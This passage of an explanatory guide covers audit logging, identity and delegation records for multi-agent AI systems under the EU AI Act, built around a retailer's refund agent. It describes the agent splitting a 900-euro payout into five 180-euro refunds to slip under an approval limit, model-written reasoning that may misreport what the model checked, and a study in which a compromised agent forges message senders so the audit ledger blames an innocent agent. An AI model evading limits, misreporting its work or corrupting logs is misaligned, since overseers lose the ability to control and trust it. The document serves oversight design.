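Suppose the retailer also uses agents from three vendors to hire shop staff. The first extracts information from CVs into a database, the second scores and ranks the applicants, and the third books interviews with the people a recruiter picks from the top of the list. Recruitment is in Annex III, but the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, provided they don't profile people. The Commission's examples make it fairly easy to classify each agent on its own, but the classification can change once the agents are connected.

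| Agent | On its own | In this process |
|---|---|---|
| CV agent | Exempt, because it only organises information | Probably part of a high-risk system, because its data feed the ranking |
| Ranking agent | High-risk | High-risk |
| Interview agent | Exempt, because its work is purely logistical | Probably still exempt if it books only people already chosen |

The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission explicitly includes agents that interact "through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. This stops a company from escaping the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. A procedural part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence the decision.

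The CV agent probably fails that test. If it misreads an applicant's five years of experience as five months, the ranking agent will base its score on the wrong figure, even if it works correctly. The interview agent probably passes, but only as long as it just books interviews. If it dropped applicants who took more than a day to reply, it would in effect be rejecting people.

The recruiter's involvement doesn't change the classification. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to approve its output, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

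The provider of the combined system is harder to identify. Each vendor supplied one agent, and the retailer connected them. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer arguably did the last of these when it connected the CV agent to the ranking agent. It would then also have to meet the provider's duties, including those on logging and the design of human oversight. If the ranking vendor sells its product for use with CV tools, the case for treating that vendor as the provider of the combined system is stronger. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

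The retailer's legal role also affects what information it can demand. If it becomes the provider by changing the CV agent's purpose, the CV vendor must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. The retailer should check for such a clause before connecting the agents.

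Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI systems, models, tools and components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but those of general-purpose AI models are not. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching either of these duties. The article does not mention logs, so the retailer should specify in the agreement which logs it will receive, how quickly and for how long.

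### Do the existing duties suffice?

In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that the AI Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents too. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

There is a good case for this position. Rules based on purpose apply to a hiring process whether it uses one model or thirty agents, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite them whenever the technology changes. The draft guidelines already address agents with linked actions, and Article 25 requires suppliers to share information. The 2026 regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies used to define which systems an outside assessment body may check. A separate law for agents might also take years to agree on and leave companies with two overlapping sets of duties.

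The Commission is probably right that the Act covers agents, but it remains unclear how several companies should divide the duties when their agents work together. The Act generally defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in instructions, marketing and technical documents. This definition works for the hiring process if one company designed it. If an agent chooses another company's agent while running, there may be no document describing the purpose of the combination, and perhaps no company intended the two to be combined.

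Logging has a similar problem. In the hiring process, each vendor could keep a complete log of its own agent for six months, yet an investigator might still be unable to match an applicant's CV to the score it produced. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. That arguably requires a link between the three agents' logs if the agents count as one system, but the case is much weaker if they count as separate systems. The article doesn't mention links or specify who should create them.

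Oversight has to work across the whole process too. If a recruiter stops the ranking agent, the interview agent may keep inviting people from the old list. Article 14 requires a way to bring a high-risk system to a safe halt, but if the interview agent is exempt, that duty doesn't cover it.

Article 25 wouldn't require the courier to share information about its claims agent, even if the refund agent were high-risk, because the claims agent is neither a component of the refund agent nor a tool that the retailer bought. Articles 19 and 26 could at most require the courier to keep its own log. To see that log, the retailer would need the courier's agreement, an order from a court or authority, or a right under some other law.

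## Deciding what a log entry must contain

The AI Act names few log fields and probably doesn't cover the refund agent, so the retailer has to decide what each entry should contain. It can start from the questions someone would ask after the 900-euro loss: what the agent paid and to whom, what had happened earlier in the run, whether the payments broke a rule, who asked for them, and whether anyone could have changed the log since.

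### From an auditor's questions to fields

Nian and colleagues turn questions like these into five conditions for an auditable system, each covering one part of the verdict an auditor has to reach.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the refund log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Tool, amount, recipient, time and result |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Requests, refusals, retries, hand-overs and approvals |
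| Checkable policy | Did it follow the rules? | Claim number, total paid on the claim, version of the rule |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Who asked, which agent acted, and under whose authority |
| Integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | Who wrote the entry, and what protects it from changes |

A log can meet any four of these conditions and fail the fifth. The conditions also depend on one another, since an auditor can't check a rule against an action that is missing from the log, and nobody can rely on the other four if the log is easy to alter. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence, not as a sixth condition. They don't formally prove that the five conditions are enough.

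The conditions apply to actions that are relevant to a rule, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-overs. The retailer doesn't need to record everything that happens inside the model.

### Measuring a log with a small example

Suppose the run that paid the 900 euros contained ten such actions: the claims agent's request, an order lookup, a hand-over to the photograph sub-agent, a refund attempt that timed out, five successful refunds and a closing message. The harness logged only the lookup, the five refunds and the message. Nian and colleagues define measures of how good this log is.

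| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 7 of 10 actions appear in the log | 70% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary fields in those 7 entries | 94% |
| Phase coverage | 3 of 6 phases appear in the log | 50% |
| Gap burden | Steps in the missing phases | 3 steps |
| Policy decidability | An auditor can decide 2 of 4 rules | 50% |
| Attribution completeness | 0 of 10 actions lead back to whoever started them | 0% |
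| Integrity strength | An ordinary database that staff can edit, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 0 |

If we assume each action needs five fields, the five refund entries have every field, while the lookup and the message each lack one. Average record fidelity is therefore (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 7, or 94%. The six phases are the request, lookup, hand-over, failed payment, successful payments and message.

An auditor can use the log to check whether the agent followed two of the retailer's four rules: no single refund may exceed 200 euros without approval, and the agent must look up the order before paying. The auditor can't tell whether the agent checked what had happened to the failed refund before trying again, because that attempt isn't in the log. The auditor also can't tell whether the claim as a whole needed approval, because the entries have no claim number.

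No single measure is enough to evaluate a log. A log that notes only "the agent called a tool" can have full coverage and almost no fidelity. Fidelity ignores missing actions, so a log that perfectly recorded one action out of a thousand would score 100%. Gap burden helps because a log with 90% phase coverage might lack one step or 1,000.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every measure meets a threshold that the organisation sets, but offer no evidence on where to set it. They haven't yet scored any live system on all five conditions.

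Most of the measures compare the log with what happened, which the retailer can't learn from an incomplete log. It should therefore calculate them in a staged run, where it knows every step in advance.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. They prove that if a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

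To check the rule "refunds above 200 euros per claim need approval", an auditor needs the amount, the claim number and any approval. The retailer's log contains five refunds of 180 euros to the courier, with no approvals and no claim numbers. The refunds could have been for five separate claims, which the rule allows, or for a single claim totalling 900 euros, which would have needed approval.

| What happened | Highest total on one claim | Verdict | What the log contains |
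|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid one claim in five parts | 900 euros | Broke the rule | Five refunds of 180 euros, no approvals |
| The agent paid five separate claims | 180 euros | Complied | Five refunds of 180 euros, no approvals |

The auditor could tell these cases apart if each log entry included the claim number. Without it, even a complete log of the refund agent's 438,000 refunds a year would not be enough.

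Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, because it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". It is also slightly too strict for real audits. A single 250-euro refund without approval breaks the rule whatever its claim number, and an auditor might find the missing number in the claims agent's messages. But if the number left no trace anywhere, nobody can recover it.

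The result covers only rules that software can check. No list of fields will be enough to decide whether the agent treated a customer fairly. Before the agent goes live, the retailer can list the fields that each checkable rule requires and try to decide a few invented cases from sample entries.

### One refund entry in full

Here is how the retailer could log the first 180 euros of the courier's claim, using the per-claim limit from its inventory. The names and numbers are invented.

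| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry and run | Entry 6 of run 20817 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:02:31.204 UTC |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, version 4.2 |
| Model and version | The vendor's exact model name and release |
| Autonomy level | L5 on the five-role scale, for refunds up to 200 euros per claim |
| Requested by | The courier's claims agent, in message 5512 |
| Action | Refund, through the payment service |
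| Amount and recipient | 180 euros, to the courier's account |
| Claim number | C-7731 |
| Total on this claim | 0 euros before, 180 euros after |
| Authority | Standing permission from the head of customer service, decision 88 |
| Credentials | The refund agent's own account at the payment service |
| Policy decision | Allowed under refund rule 7, version 3 |
| Approval | Not required |
| Attempt | First |
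| Result | Paid, payment reference P-90412 |
| Written by | The harness |

The entry records the autonomy level at the time of the refund because someone may change the setting later. Without that field, an investigator might judge an October refund by the autonomy level set in December.

The authority field points to a decision that has its own entry. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for each approval or waiver and what it covers. If decision 88 covers only customer refunds, the agent had no authority to pay a courier, even though the amount was within the limit. They also recommend assigning version numbers to prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies, and recording who changed them.

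The policy decision and the result need separate fields because the harness may allow a refund that the payment service then rejects. The harness should also calculate the total on the claim, because a total supplied by the model could be wrong.

The next 180 euros would take the claim over its limit, so the policy decision becomes "held for approval" and the result becomes "not paid".

### Entries for refusals, retries, hand-overs and approvals

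That held payment should have its own entry even though no money moved. If the agent had first asked to pay 900 euros at once, been refused, and then requested five smaller payments, the refusal would be the best evidence that it had worked around the limit. A log of only successful payments would include the five smaller ones but omit the refusal.

When a refund request times out, the payment service may or may not have paid the refund. An agent that retries without checking may pay it twice, and a log that keeps only the last attempt would omit the likely cause. Each attempt needs its own entry, with a reference to any previous attempt.

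A handover entry should name both agents, the task and any limits on it. Otherwise, the receiving agent appears to have started the work itself. The retailer also needs a way to match the two agents' logs, which the next section covers.

For approvals, the entry should include who decided, when, and what they saw. If it contains only "approved", a reviewer can't tell whether the manager approved "180 euros for a damaged parcel" or a 900-euro claim.

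Logs should also distinguish between something that didn't happen and something that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, though they consider the problem unsolved. In the refund entry, "not required" shows that the harness checked, whereas a blank could mean that it never did.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The retailer may be able to take some field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the data programs produce about their own operation. Its conventions for generative AI describe an agent's work as spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool.

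OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August the repository had "Development" status and no official release. Some field names have already changed, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing tools should keep using their old version by default. Two agents can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same field.

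The default settings are a bigger problem for the retailer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that the entry for a tool call name the tool, but it leaves out the values sent to the tool and the result unless someone turns them on. A default entry could show that the agent called the refund tool but not how much it refunded. The default is reasonable, because this content is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space.

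The agent's identity and version go in a different span, which covers the agent's whole run, and are required only when available. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields at the time of the move, has no fields for approvals, autonomy levels, authority or policy decisions. The retailer can add its own, but other companies' software won't automatically know how to process them.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

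*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed specifically for auditing AI agents. Every entry has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the agent's software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Tool calls, decisions, delegations, errors and requests for human help each have their own entry type. When a policy check blocks a decision, the software must record the refusal before the action could have run, because a later entry wouldn't prove that the check stopped the action.

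The format alone would still not solve the retailer's problem. To protect privacy, it stores the values sent to a tool only as a hash, a short code computed from the data. An auditor who already has the original values can confirm that they match, but can't recover them from the hash. In the draft's example of a 500-pound transfer, the amount is readable only because it also appears in an optional field for the action's cost. The format has no field for a claim number, though users can add their own details.

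The draft's "trust levels", L0 to L4, measure how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity. They are easy to confuse with autonomy levels, but an L4 agent might need approval for everything or for nothing.

Sharif's proposal is an individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has no official standing. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, listed no working stream and no intended status as a standard. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Its legal sections also need checking, because they still give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties and describe ISO/IEC 24970, the draft logging standard, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The retailer could borrow ideas from the draft but shouldn't present it to customers or regulators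 as an accepted standard.

### Translating several vendors' logs into one schema

If the refund agent produced OpenTelemetry data and the courier later agreed to share entries in Sharif's format, the retailer would have to translate both into its own schema.

| Retailer's field | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | In the span for the agent's run, if available | Mandatory |
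| Model | In the span for the agent's run, if available | Optional |
| Amount | In the tool's input, if switched on | Hash of the tool's input |
| Claim number | No separate field | No separate field |
| Autonomy level | None | None |
| Authority | None | Optional reference to a policy |
| Policy decision | None | Decision entry |
| Approval | None | Optional field for human intervention |
| Result | Tool's output, if switched on, and any error | Outcome, plus a hash of the tool's output |

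Translation can't fill a field missing from the original log, and it can change the meaning of the fields that are there. In Sharif's format, an entry written before a payment has the outcome "success" if the agent received permission to proceed, and a later entry gives the result of the payment itself. A careless translation could count both entries as payments and report a 180-euro payment as 360 euros. OpenTelemetry has a field for errors but none for policy refusals, so a blocked refund might look like a technical fault.

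The retailer should keep each original entry beside its translation and note which version of the format the translation uses. It should mark each empty field as "not applicable", "not recorded" or "withheld". Otherwise, software that looks for missing approvals will raise an alarm about every agent whose log has no approval field.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that fitting the conventions to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the result needs maintenance as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

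The retailer needs log entries from both the gateway and the harness. Wang, who writes for a company that sells a gateway, explains that a gateway can log only the model and tool traffic that passes through it. It misses planning and tools that run inside the agent's own software.

Before buying an agent, the retailer can find many of these gaps with the Auditability Card, a set of six questions from Nian and colleagues. Here are possible answers for the refund agent, once it uses the full log entry above.

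| Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the log contain? | Lookups, refunds, messages and hand-overs, with their details |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Requests, refusals, retries, approvals and results |
| Which rules can software check? | The claim limit and other mechanical rules, but not fairness |
| How far back does responsibility go? | To the claims agent's message, but not to anyone at the courier |
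| What protects the entries from changes? | Nothing yet |
| What if entries are missing? | Staff compare the log with the payment service's records |

The two weakest answers concern the courier and the protection of the log, so the retailer should work on those next. A vendor that can't answer the questions at all probably hasn't designed its product for auditing.

### Full transcripts or selected events

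Keeping everything might seem safer, because nobody can foresee every question an auditor will ask. A full transcript might contain the claim number that the log's designer forgot, and it would preserve the exact wording of the claims agent's messages.

But a transcript contains customers' messages, addresses and photographs, most of which are irrelevant to any rule, and reviewers would struggle to search 1,200 transcripts a day. A transcript may also omit important actions by software outside the model, such as approving a payment or changing a limit, because it includes only the text that the model received or produced.

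Structured entries need much less storage. Sharif estimates that each entry takes up between 500 and 2,000 bytes. Even if each refund produced ten entries of the largest size, the retailer would store only about 24 megabytes a day.

It is probably best to log selected events in full and keep transcripts separately, linked from each entry. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for live systems that handle sensitive or bulky content, partly because it allows separate access controls. Sharif's draft likewise bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit log but allows them in a separate, linked system. With separate storage, the retailer could delete a transcript after a few months and still know what the agent paid, on which claim and under which rule.

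### What a model's stated reasoning can prove

Transcripts may also include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. An unaltered record proves that the model produced that text at that point, but not that the text describes the real cause of the action. The model may leave out what led to its choice, or mention a check that never took place.

Suppose the refund agent wrote that it would pay the 900 euros in parts to stay below the limit. That would be valuable evidence that it considered both the claim's total and the limit, and a strong lead for investigators. But if its reasoning didn't mention the limit, that wouldn't clear the agent. Either way, the retailer can establish the breach from the amounts, the claim number and the missing approval, without knowing why the agent split the payment.

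Investigators can test some of the agent's statements against other log entries. If the agent wrote that it had checked the parcel's tracking record, the log should contain the tool call for that check.

Sharif's format has optional fields for a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. The example entry for a payment lists a confidence score of 0.97 and two alternatives. A matching hash shows that the reasoning text is unchanged, but the text may still be inaccurate. The confidence score is hard to interpret unless the developer tests it against real results and explains how the software calculates it.

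### Matching the detail to autonomy and risk

The retailer could record the same core fields for every action and add more detail depending on the possible harm and the person's role.

| Action | Level | When to write entries | Extra detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | L5 | Afterwards | Which record the agent read, but no copy of it |
| Draft a reply to a customer | L2 | When staff send it | The draft and the version sent |
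| Refund within the claim limit | L5 | Before and after | The full refund entry and a link to the transcript |
| Refund above the claim limit | L4 | Before, at the approval and after | What the manager saw and decided |

The more autonomy an agent has over an action, the more detail the log entry usually needs, because the log may be the only way a person learns of the action. But the order lookup needs little detail despite its L5 rating, since it changes nothing. Refunds above the limit need the most, even though the agent has less freedom, because the log must show both what the agent proposed and what the manager knew.

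For high-risk systems, Sharif would require one log entry before and another after any action that moves money, changes something outside the agent or delegates work. The retailer could sensibly do the same for refunds. If the harness crashed halfway through a payment, the first entry would show that a payment might be missing from the log.

The extra checks should barely slow the agent down. Aegis, Nian and colleagues' system for intercepting tool calls, took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check a call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The research group that built Aegis also tested it, so the retailer should measure the delay on its own system.

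The retailer should log every small refund in as much detail as a large one, since the 900-euro loss consisted entirely of small refunds. Engineers often log only a sample of events when they monitor performance, but here the retailer needs entries for at least two of the five payments to see that the claim had passed 200 euros. If each entry had a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the retailer would have two or more of them only about 8% of the time.

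Whenever an agent's owner raises its autonomy level, the new logging settings should take effect before the new level does, because the retailer can't add fields to entries that the harness has already written.

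## Linking records across agents and organisations

Even a complete refund entry covers only what the refund agent's harness could record. The courier's message is in the retailer's message channel log, the photograph check is in the sub-agent's log, and the payment is in the payment service's log. Joining these entries into one audit trail requires each system to record which task its entry belongs to, which earlier step caused it, and on whose authority the system acted.

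### One identifier for the whole task

The usual method of linking records comes from web services. The first system to handle a request creates a random identifier and sends it with every call it makes. Each system that receives a call writes the identifier in its own log and passes it on, so an investigator can later collect every entry that contains it. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a short, four-part header for this purpose.

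| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Identifies the format |
| Trace ID | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | Stays the same for the whole task |
| Parent ID | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | Identifies the step that made this call |
| Flags | 01 | Signals that the caller may have recorded the step |

When the refund agent's harness calls the payment service, it sends the same trace ID, along with the identifier of its current step as the parent ID. The payment service logs both and gives its step a new identifier, which becomes the parent ID in any call it makes. The trace ID groups the log entries, and the parent IDs link them in a tree that shows which step led to which.

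The harness should attach the header, because a model may make mistakes when copying the 32-character trace ID into every message. The trace ID should also be stored with approvals. A manager may approve a payment hours later in a different program, and the approval will be missing from the trail unless that program stores the ID.

A trace covers only what followed from one request. If the claims agent had sent five messages asking for 180 euros each, the retailer could have ended up with five traces, each containing one ordinary payment. Only the claim number would connect them. The retailer's log entries therefore need business identifiers, such as the claim number, order number and payment reference, as well as trace IDs.

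The flag in the last part is advisory, so each system decides what to record, and many keep only a sample. The retailer should ignore the flag for its audit log and record every relevant step.

### When one agent drops the identifier

A system that receives a call without the header normally creates a new trace ID. If the refund agent's harness fails to send the header to the payment service, all five payments still go through and no error appears. But each payment is recorded in its own new trace, with no link to the trace that contains the courier's request for money, so the retailer's traces don't show why the payments were made.

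The payment reference is a better way to match the entries than time, because the harness and the payment service both record it. The retailer makes a refund every 72 seconds on average, so a window of five minutes either side of a payment contains about eight refunds. But the harness never receives a reference for a refund attempt that times out, which makes that attempt the hardest to match even though it most needs checking.

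The retailer can look for broken links before anything goes wrong. Its payment service never starts work by itself, so any trace that begins there has lost its identifier on the way. An entry whose parent appears in no log suggests that an entry is missing. A daily search for both problems would find most of these faults.

Some systems deliberately start a new trace at trust boundaries, which W3C allows because a shared identifier lets an outside company work out which requests belong together. W3C also warns that a hostile caller could send colliding trace IDs and make the monitoring data unusable. The retailer should therefore open its own trace when a courier's message arrives and keep the courier's identifier in a separate field. The courier can still use that identifier to find its own entries, and a false one can't damage the retailer's trail.

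The standard bans personal data in its headers. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes a companion header that carries the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This header would be useful within the retailer, but the retailer should remove it from anything it sends to the courier.

### Synchronised clocks

Suppose the courier's message arrives at 10:01:58 and the refund agent makes its first payment at 10:02:31. If the payment service's clock is 40 seconds slow, it logs the payment at 10:01:51. When investigators sort the entries by time, the agent will seem to have paid seven seconds before the request arrived.

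A parent ID shows that a payment came after the request that caused it, because the payment's entry refers back to the request. Parent IDs don't help to order two steps when neither caused the other, such as a payment and a manager's decision to lower the limit in the same minute. The recorded order of those steps depends entirely on the clocks that timestamped them.

The retailer should set all its machines from the same time source, log times in UTC and record how far each clock drifts. It can't set the courier's clock, but it can compare the timestamp on each incoming message with its arrival time. If the courier's timestamps are always about 40 seconds behind, its clock is probably slow, and investigators can correct for that.

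### Credentials that name the agent and the person

A trace shows what caused a payment but not who had the authority to make it. That depends on how the agent signs in to the payment service.

| How the refund agent signs in | What the payment service can record | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared staff account | Customer service paid 180 euros | Which person or agent did it |
| Token for the manager alone | The manager paid | That an agent was involved |
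| The agent's own account | The refund agent paid | Who it was acting for |
| Token naming both | The refund agent paid on the manager's behalf | Whether the manager's permission covered couriers |

If a retailer's agents share an account, staff only need to set up one password for all of them, but they can't tell the agents' actions apart or withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the others. Separate accounts fix both problems but still don't identify the person an agent is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which the final credential identifies the software but not the user, so a service can verify the caller but can't connect the action to the original permission.

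The tokens in the table come from OAuth, a widely used set of standards that lets one program access another with limited permissions. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) defines how a program can swap one token for another that names two parties, a subject and an actor. In the retailer's case, the subject is the head of customer service and the actor is the refund agent. If the refund agent hands the photograph to its sub-agent, a new token can name the sub-agent as the current actor, with the refund agent nested inside it as a previous actor, which gives a history of the delegation.

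A service deciding whether to allow an action must ignore the previous actors in this history, who are listed only for information. Exchanging a token is a one-time event, so cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the second. If the manager withdraws the refund agent's permission at noon, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, so the log should include each token's expiry time.

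*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording who passed on authority doesn't reduce that authority either. The sub-agent only needs to read one photograph, but the token exchange standard doesn't ensure that its token excludes refunds. The retailer has to configure that restriction itself.

Several proposals would adapt OAuth for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards without inventing a new protocol. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a successor had appeared under the group's name by September 2026. According to the website API Evangelist, the draft calls fixed API keys an antipattern for identifying agents. The courier's claims agent uses such a key, so anyone who copies it can pose as that agent.

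Two other drafts address the delegation history. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common way to name the acting agent and its type. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and check the chain, some of which reveal only part of it. Both aim to fill a gap described in the survey *AI Identity* (2026), which found no protocol that could prove which person had authorised which agent to take a particular action three or four handovers later. The retailer's chains are mostly shorter, so it can already get useful records from token exchange.

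### The auditing architecture drafted at the IETF

Trace IDs and tokens come from different standards, and neither includes what the user originally wanted. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes combining all three. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company's log might show a valid booking, but the user can't tell which agent went wrong without a record that links the request to the purchase.

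The draft has four types of record, which fit the courier's claim like this:

| Record type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Intent: requests, approvals and refusals | The claims agent asks for 900 euros |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and its limits | The refund agent lets its sub-agent read a photograph |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do | The manager allows refunds up to 200 euros |
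| Action | Execution, recorded where it took effect | The payment service pays 180 euros |

All four types of record share a trace ID and refer to an earlier event. Action records also name the agent, the party it acted for and the delegation chain. An auditor can replay the authorisation records to find out what an agent was allowed to do at 10:02 on a particular day, whereas an ordinary log might contain only the agent's current permissions.

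Each participant writes its own records. The payment service records the request that reached it, which may differ from the agent's account of it. A separate auditing service then collects and signs the records. It can also register them with a transparency log, an append-only list run by another party, which issues a receipt proving that a record existed at that time. The draft calls the transparency log optional in one place but expects consequential records to go there in another.

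Linking records also reveals information. If the retailer sent its full delegation chain to the courier, the courier could learn which agents the retailer uses and roughly how much work each claim involves. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace the chain with a meaningless reference number before sending anything outside. Only that company can look up what the number stands for.

The draft is an early proposal from two people, not an adopted standard. Its field names are placeholders, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The retailer can still adopt the four record types in its own schema. It explicitly doesn't solve the case of a service that refuses to record its side of events, which is the retailer's problem with the courier.

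### What the Agent2Agent protocol carries

If the claims agent and the refund agent communicate through a standard protocol, it will probably be Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) compares what A2A standardises with what it leaves to others. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps in A2A, but the protocol's own documents support most of the comparison.

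| Information | Does A2A carry it? |
|---|---|
| Task ID, and a context ID that groups related tasks | Yes |
| A request for authorisation, passed back up the chain | Yes |
| What the resulting permission covers and when it ends | No |
| The name of the operation requested | No; the receiving agent infers it from the message |
| The user's identity | Not in the message itself |
| Trace ID | Optionally, in a web header |

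The task ID is the most useful of these for auditing. The agent that receives a request assigns the ID and returns it to the sender, so the retailer and the courier can both log the same ID. The A2A project's 2025 guidance recommends that both sides log it. An agent can also reply with a plain message without opening a task, so the retailer should set up its refund agent to open one for every claim.

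A task ID covers only one handover, though. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) explains that each further handover is a new request, with the agent in the middle as the caller. If the refund agent used A2A to pass the photograph to its sub-agent, the sub-agent would see a request from the refund agent and nothing about the courier. The trace ID would connect the two tasks, but it travels outside the A2A message. An add-on from Aion sends it in a header, but the header is optional and the reply doesn't include it.

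A2A also covers only part of the authorisation process. The refund agent can pause a task and ask for approval, and agents further up can pass the request on until it reaches a person, but A2A doesn't define what that person's approval permits. It might cover one payment or every later payment on the claim, so the retailer has to decide and record which. AGNTCY outlines a token that would define this by naming the person, both agents, the task and the permitted action, but it doesn't issue such tokens yet.

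Agents can also publish a signed card listing their skills. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that a valid signature proves nobody has altered the card, but that the retailer must still decide whether to trust the company behind it. Ghumare adds that one request can cross several layers of software, each with its own traces, and recommends labelling them with the task and context IDs from the start.

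### The Connexin study

All these links depend on the sender's name being correct. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested this on Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research, after it had passed all of its own checks. Connexin keeps each agent in its own container, a sealed-off software environment. Agents can communicate only through a relay, which checks whether each message is allowed and records it in a ledger.

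The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken over one agent, and tested four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | Original system | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | An agent stays within its permitted role and routes | Blocked 500 of 500 attempts | Blocked 500 of 500 |
| Attribution | Every action leads back to the agent that took it | Blocked 0 of 200 | Blocked 300 of 300 |
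| Non-interference | No agent can read or alter another's work | Blocked 0 of 200 | Blocked 200 of 200 |
| Protected oversight | Agents can't read the ledger, and data leaves only by approved routes | Blocked 0 of 200 | Blocked 200 of 200 |

The original system met its containment requirement every time but failed the other three requirements in all 600 attempts. The fixed version faced 300 attempts on attribution because one attribution test applied only to that version.

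The ledger made things worse by recording all 100 messages with a forged sender as genuine messages from an innocent agent. An investigator would have confidently blamed that agent, and perhaps its model or instructions. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that a trusted but wrong log is worse than a missing one, which seems right because a gap at least prompts someone to look further.

The main fix was to give each agent its own credential and have the relay identify the sender from that, instead of using the name written in the message. The relay also limited access to mailboxes and the ledger, rejected repeated requests and removed the agents' route to the internet. For each refused request, the fixed version recorded the actual sender next to the name the sender had claimed. The change to the relay took about 80 lines of code.

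The fix slowed the relay only slightly. Sending a small message through the relay took a median of 0.29 milliseconds longer than sending it directly in the original system, and 0.53 milliseconds longer in the fixed one. The extra quarter of a millisecond made no practical difference because agents checked their mailboxes only every half second. In a load test with 16 simultaneous senders, all running inside one agent's container, the fixed relay handled 8% fewer messages per second than the original.

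The study used one machine, two agents and a scripted attacker with no language model, so it shows what a compromised agent could do but not how often one would do it. The researchers also designed the fix around the same requirements they tested. They didn't test attacks on the relay itself, which could still write false entries. But the basic flaw is easy to repeat, so the retailer should check whether its harness fills in "requested by" from the text of a message. If it does, any sender can put the courier's name there.

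### Evidence from the courier's side of the boundary

The retailer can't make the courier open its log, but it can insist on evidence for each message that crosses the boundary. A signed receipt would work like this:

1. The claims agent signs its message with the courier's private key. The signature covers the sender, recipient, message number, time, claim number and a hash of the text.
2. The retailer's message channel checks the signature with the courier's public key and refuses the message if it doesn't match.
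3. The retailer returns a signed receipt with the same message number and hash, the time of arrival and the task ID.
4. Each company keeps the other's signed copy.

Afterwards, the courier can't plausibly deny sending the message unless someone stole its key, and the retailer can't deny receiving it. The two companies need separate private keys because, as Donno and colleagues found, a shared key proves only that someone who held it produced the evidence, so either company could have written the message.

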